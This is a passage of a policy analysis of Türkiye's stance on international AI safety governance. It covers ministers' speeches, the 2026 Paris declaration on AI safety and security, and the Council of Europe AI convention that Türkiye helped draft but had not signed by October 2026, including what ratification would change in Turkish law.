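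He presumably meant the network that the ten countries and the EU planned in Seoul, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Opening it up would change Türkiye's position considerably, because the members could teach Turkish specialists to run the tests and include them in joint exercises. Existing members might reasonably hesitate, because some tests lose their value once developers know the questions, and attackers can use detailed results to find a model's weaknesses. A network open to all would probably need an inner circle for sensitive material, and Türkiye might be outside that circle too.

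Fidan also argued for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments under common rules, much as the AI Action Plan seeks acceptance abroad for Turkish certificates. Turkish officials could then rely on a British institute's test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, which would save scarce evaluators a lot of duplicated work. But developers may take their models to whichever country tests least thoroughly. Common rules would prevent this only if they specified how demanding a test has to be, and countries would find that much harder to agree on than the principle of mutual recognition.

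Finally, he told the meeting that global trust in AI depends on every country having scientific capacity and the means to evaluate models. He also mentioned the Action Plan and offered to share Türkiye's capacity and experience.

Kacır, the industry minister, took up similar themes at the TRT World Forum in Istanbul on 7 November. According to *Bakan Kacır*, a report by the Turkish news agency DHA, he said that no nation could overcome the challenges of AI alone and that Türkiye was determined to help shape a global framework based on human responsibility, safety and the meaningful participation of all nations. He called clear rules, effective oversight and the protection of fundamental rights core duties of government, and favoured a human-centred, risk-based approach.

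Most of the figures Kacır gave were about capacity. He said Türkiye had trained 82,000 university students in AI skills, and 9,000 researchers had used its national supercomputing facilities. European programmes had given Turkish researchers and start-ups free computing worth $100 million. TRT World reported that at an earlier forum he had called AI a "lever of power" in the hands of a few large American and Chinese companies. The two ministers' arguments were broadly compatible, though Fidan was talking about access to tests and Kacır mostly about the ability to build AI.

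### The Paris declaration of November 2026

Two days after Kacır's speech, France brought governments and companies together to support a more detailed text. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) are the same document under two names. Türkiye is not among the nine countries listed in the Dutch copy, dated 10 November, which are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

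The document does not explain Türkiye's absence, but only five of the Call's first 20 countries appear in it, so Türkiye is in the same position as Germany, Spain, Singapore and a dozen others. The declaration still covers much of what Fidan had asked for in October. Its supporters want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and plan to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also see a role for the evaluation network in making methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training.

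### Who would have to act on the Call

The Call's first demand falls on companies, but they will not impose strict mandatory testing on themselves. A government has to require it, and the governments with the most power to do so are those of the countries where the developers are based. Türkiye's leverage is its market. It could bar developers from offering frontier models to Turkish customers without results from an independent evaluator, but it has no AI law in force to support such a rule, and a developer might respond by keeping its model out of Türkiye. Making test results a condition of public contracts looks more realistic. To comply with the demand itself, rather than only ask other countries to act, Türkiye would have to publish a requirement that specifies which tests count and who may run them.

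Türkiye has more to do under the second demand, since it is one of the governments to which the demand is addressed. It already has a seat on the joint committee that writes international AI standards. Incident reporting is less settled. The Cyber Security Directorate's new AI department is responsible for the public sector, but a company in Izmir whose AI agent broke into someone else's system would need to know which office to tell, what to include and how quickly to report. Officials would then need a channel for warning other countries. A rule that settled those points, and some reports sent under it, would be good evidence of compliance.

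Testing frontier models is harder still, and Türkiye does not appear to have a public institute devoted to it. The obvious candidate is TÜBİTAK's AI institute, which Kacır described as bringing scientific expertise together with the needs of industry. TÜBİTAK also runs ARF ACC, which the chair of the parliamentary AI commission called the country's most powerful supercomputer, according to TBMM, the Turkish parliament. Besides computing power, evaluators need specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and they need developers' permission to examine closed models beyond what ordinary customers can see. A small Turkish team could start with openly available models and tests in Turkish, and publish its findings.

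Türkiye can pursue the third demand with only the diplomats it already has. The Foreign Ministry can propose text at the UN, seek co-sponsors and argue for an institution with particular powers. But the demand is only that states "explore" creating one, so a government could claim to have met it by attending a seminar. A written Turkish position on who would verify what, and which thresholds would trigger a meeting, would be more convincing. Fidan's reported proposals in October were about widening an existing network, which also fits the demand's wording, and none dealt with the design of a new institution.

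### Whether the endorsement is worth anything

Endorsing the Call would require almost no sacrifice from Türkiye. It has no frontier developer that would have to delay a release, and the expensive obligations in the first demand would fall on firms in other countries. No companies back the Call, and a sceptic might add that even their signatures would not guarantee much. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the November declaration in Paris lacked teeth.

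The reply is that frontier models can harm a country that doesn't build them. For example, someone could use a model developed in California to attack a Turkish hospital's network and harm its patients. Turkish officials would want to know beforehand what the model could do, but at present they depend on what developers and foreign institutes choose to tell them. On this view, countries without developers have the clearest interest in independent testing, because they bear some of the risk and receive little of the profit.

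This is a good argument for why Türkiye should want the Call to succeed, but it doesn't show that Türkiye will help it succeed. Most of what Fidan requested in October would benefit Türkiye rather than burden it. Paying for a permanent testing team or creating a legal duty to report serious incidents would be better evidence that Türkiye will act.

The endorsement may have had a small diplomatic downside, though. On 2 September 2026 Türkiye was among the G20 members in Chapel Hill, where the American hosts wanted no new bodies to oversee AI. Nineteen days later it backed a text calling for UN members to explore creating one. Both texts are worded loosely enough for a government to accept them together, but Türkiye will have to choose if a concrete proposal for an institution comes to a vote.

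## The Council of Europe treaty that Türkiye has not signed

Türkiye helped negotiate the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. In February 2025 officials told parliament that Türkiye would soon sign the convention, but it had not done so by late October 2026.

### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, on which all 46 member states have a seat, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention is addressed to governments and contains almost no direct rules for developers. Each party must "adopt or maintain" laws or other measures that achieve certain results, so a country whose laws already achieve them doesn't need new ones. The measures should be stricter where harm is more likely or more serious.

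The convention sets out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Most of this is also in the OECD's principles. The convention goes further on politics by requiring parties to try to prevent the use of AI to undermine elections, the separation of powers or the independence of judges.

The treaty's articles on remedies are more concrete. If a public body uses a scoring system to help decide who receives a disability benefit, and the system could significantly affect human rights, the government must ensure that the system and its use are documented. Rejected applicants must be able to get enough information to contest the decision, even if an official made it and the score only "substantially informed" it. They must also be able to complain to a competent authority.

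The convention also requires governments to have a framework for managing risk. The framework must cover identifying what a system might do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, judging how likely and how severe the harm is, reducing it, and keeping records. These steps must be repeated over the system's life, with testing before first use "where appropriate". The convention itself bans no use of AI, but each party must assess whether it needs to ban or suspend some uses.

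Every party must designate one or more independent bodies to check compliance at home. The Conference of the Parties, to which only parties belong, can identify problems and recommend how to interpret the text, but it cannot fine anyone. Within a year of the convention's entry into force, the parties must agree by consensus on the Conference's rules of procedure, which will also govern how they report. A country that joins early can therefore block rules it dislikes, which ought to appeal to a government that wants to help write international standards.

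### Companies, national security and defence

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 says each party must either apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks those companies create. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

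Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's obligations to companies. Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act.

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. No court oversees the convention, so each government will in practice be the first judge of what counts as national security.

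### Who has signed

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty register, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, and Türkiye was not among them. Türkiye was also absent from the Council of Europe's own list in early June. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026), and the October copy of the register shows no later signatures.

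Türkiye did not sign the convention in September 2024, despite online claims that it did. The register lists ten signatures on 5 September, the day the convention opened for signature: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The mistake may come from descriptions of the convention as the work of all 46 Council of Europe members, who all took part in drafting it but did not all sign it.

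Of the Council of Europe's 46 members, 27 belong to the EU, which signed for them as a bloc. This is why a Council of Europe leaflet can count "all G7 members" among the signatories even though France, Germany and Italy do not appear in the register. Of the other 19 members, 15 had signed, while Türkiye, Azerbaijan, Monaco and Serbia had not. Türkiye and Serbia were also the only two of the nine candidates for EU membership that had not signed.

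In early December 2025, eight of the 19, including Türkiye, had yet to sign. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania then signed within about six months, so a late signature by Türkiye would not be unusual.

The convention is not yet in force. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026) and was still the only one to have done so in October. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. Three months must pass after the last of these, and the convention then takes effect on the first day of the following month. Even if four countries ratified in December 2026, it would not take effect before 1 April 2027.

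### Türkiye at the negotiating table

Türkiye took the drafting seriously enough to send 28 people to the negotiating committee's meeting in January 2024, four months before adoption. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) has 29 Turkish entries, but one analyst appears twice. The delegation was the largest from any member state, while Azerbaijan, Monaco and Serbia sent one person each. Six of the Turkish delegates came from the presidency's Digital Transformation Office, six were judges from the Ministry of Justice, four worked for the Ministry of Industry and Technology, and twelve were diplomats or specialists in EU affairs.

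A long list of delegates does not prove influence, and France and Germany sent only two people each. But TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025), the minutes of a 4 February 2025 hearing of parliament's AI commission, shows what the Turkish delegation argued for. Şeyma Özcan, who ran international relations at the Digital Transformation Office and had negotiated in person, told MPs that the committee spent four rounds, a whole year, on whether the convention should cover companies as well as public bodies.

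The EU wanted the same principles for the public and private sectors, and Türkiye supported this position. The United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Israel and Japan wanted to treat the two separately. Özcan asked why an AI product should face different human rights standards because a company had made it. She also said the United States opposed compulsory risk assessments for companies, a position she found foreign to Türkiye's legal tradition. Under its customs union with the EU, Türkiye follows European product rules, and its authorities check goods on the market.

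The choice in Article 3 was the compromise. İlayda Süer, a policy analyst at the office, explained that the negotiators wanted the observer countries on board because the treaty would achieve little without them. The negotiators had added a statement that every country should do its utmost to include the private sector over time, but Özcan said it was not binding. The final text still obliges parties to address private-sector risks through one of the two options in Article 3.

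All five countries that Özcan named as opponents of the broader scope have since signed. Türkiye, which argued for it, has not.

### What officials told parliament

At the start of the hearing, Yunus Emre, an opposition MP from Istanbul, said that as far as he knew Türkiye had not signed the convention, and invited anyone with newer information to correct him. He wanted the commission to consider AI's effects on democracy and human rights as well as on the economy. The chair, Fatih Dönmez, replied that these subjects would be on the agenda.

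Later in the session, Yusuf Tancan, the acting head of the Digital Transformation Office, confirmed what Emre had said. His office had conducted all the negotiations for Türkiye, led its delegation and held a seat on the committee's bureau, the small group that steers the committee's work. The office and the Foreign Ministry were now preparing for the signature, and Türkiye would sign "in the near future". He mentioned no objection to the text. He also told MPs that binding agreements were widely seen as unavoidable because people can misuse AI across borders.

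### Possible reasons for the delay

The Turkish government does not appear to have explained publicly why it has not signed. The explanations below are inferences, and more than one may be true.

The government may be waiting for a domestic AI law. At the hearing, Tancan said that his office and the industry ministry were drafting rules in line with the EU's AI Act. Some officials wanted to begin with regulations, which are quicker to issue, while his office thought a statute should follow without delay. Türkiye has waited for a domestic law before. It signed the Council of Europe's data protection convention on the day it opened in January 1981 but ratified it only in 2016, the year parliament passed a data protection law. That precedent explains a delay in ratifying much better than a failure to sign. Türkiye could also sign before deciding how to treat companies, since it can declare its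 choice when it ratifies. Only three of the 21 signatories had made such a declaration by October.

Security is another possible reason Türkiye has not signed. Tancan described armed drones that use AI to detect targets and fly autonomously, but the convention's defence exemption should cover these, and Israel and Ukraine both signed while at war. Policing is harder to reconcile with the convention. Tancan also praised facial recognition for improving public security, and Turkish data protection law exempts preventive and intelligence work for public order as well as for national security. The convention has no exemption for public order, and Türkiye could not add one because the only reservation allowed is for federal states. The interior ministry would have some reason to object, though there is no public evidence that it did.

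Türkiye may also be reluctant to accept more scrutiny of its human rights record. It withdrew from the Council of Europe's convention on violence against women in 2021, and in 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it had failed to obey an earlier judgment requiring the release of the philanthropist Osman Kavala. But the AI convention gives that court no new powers, and reporting to a conference of other governments is milder scrutiny than a court's. Türkiye also argued for a broader treaty, which would be odd if its main worry was oversight, though its position could have changed since.

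The simplest explanation is that nobody senior has made signing a priority. The Digital Transformation Office, which had negotiated the convention and was preparing the signature, closed less than two months after Tancan's testimony. Anadolu Ajansı's account of the AI Action Plan's diplomatic goals lists the OECD, the UN, the G20, UNESCO, a global AI safety network and three standards bodies, but not the Council of Europe. This explanation fits the timing better than the others, but it is incomplete because the Foreign Ministry was involved throughout and could have completed the process. The ministry has had time for AI, as Fidan's part in the October meeting on the Call for Control shows.

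### What ratification would change in Turkish law

Signing alone would change nothing in a Turkish court. Article 90 of the constitution governs what would happen next:

1. Parliament would vote on a law approving ratification. It could accept or reject the convention but not rewrite it. Article 90 lets some short-term economic and technical agreements skip this step, but not agreements that affect individuals' rights.
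2. The president would ratify the convention, and Türkiye would deposit the document in Strasbourg with its declaration on companies. If the convention was already in force, it would bind Türkiye after the same three-month wait.
3. Once the convention had the force of law, nobody could ask the Constitutional Court to strike it down as unconstitutional.
4. If a Turkish statute conflicted with it on a matter of fundamental rights, judges would have to apply the convention, under a rule that parliament added in 2004.

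This might matter for the disability benefit. Turkish data protection law lets people object to an unfavourable result if it comes exclusively from automated analysis. A public body could argue that this right no longer applies once an official has looked at the score and signed the refusal. The convention also covers decisions that an AI system substantially informed, so a rejected applicant could ask a judge to follow the broader rule.

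The judge might refuse, because most of the convention requires governments to adopt measures, and a court could decide that it gives individuals no rights until parliament has passed those measures. The rule on conflicting statutes would then not apply. It may also not apply where a statute is merely silent. Ratification would give Turkish lawyers a serious argument that they lack today, but it would not guarantee that they win.

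It would also be reversible. Parliament had approved the convention on violence against women by law, but a presidential decision alone took Türkiye out of it. A party can leave the AI convention with a little over three months' notice.

### Whether the convention binds anyone

Critics consider the convention too vague and too full of exemptions to bind anyone, and much of its wording supports them. Governments must "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people know when they are dealing with a machine. They must take measures on reliability "as appropriate", and these "could include" requirements on quality and security. Even remedies are required only to the extent that a country's other international obligations already require them. A government could probably meet much of this by presenting its existing laws favourably.

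The critics may well be right that the treaty will change little in the EU, where the AI Act already contains far more detailed rules. But Türkiye has no AI law in force, so even loosely worded duties would add something. They would also apply to public bodies first, which matters because the Turkish state is a keen user of AI.

A few duties are also hard to avoid. A party must report to the conference on what it has done about both public bodies and companies. The domestic overseer must be independent and impartial, with the powers, expertise and resources to do its work. Türkiye's new National AI Board, which the president chairs, would not qualify. The government would have to give the task to a body such as the data protection authority or the national human rights institution, pay for AI specialists, and let them examine systems that ministries already use.
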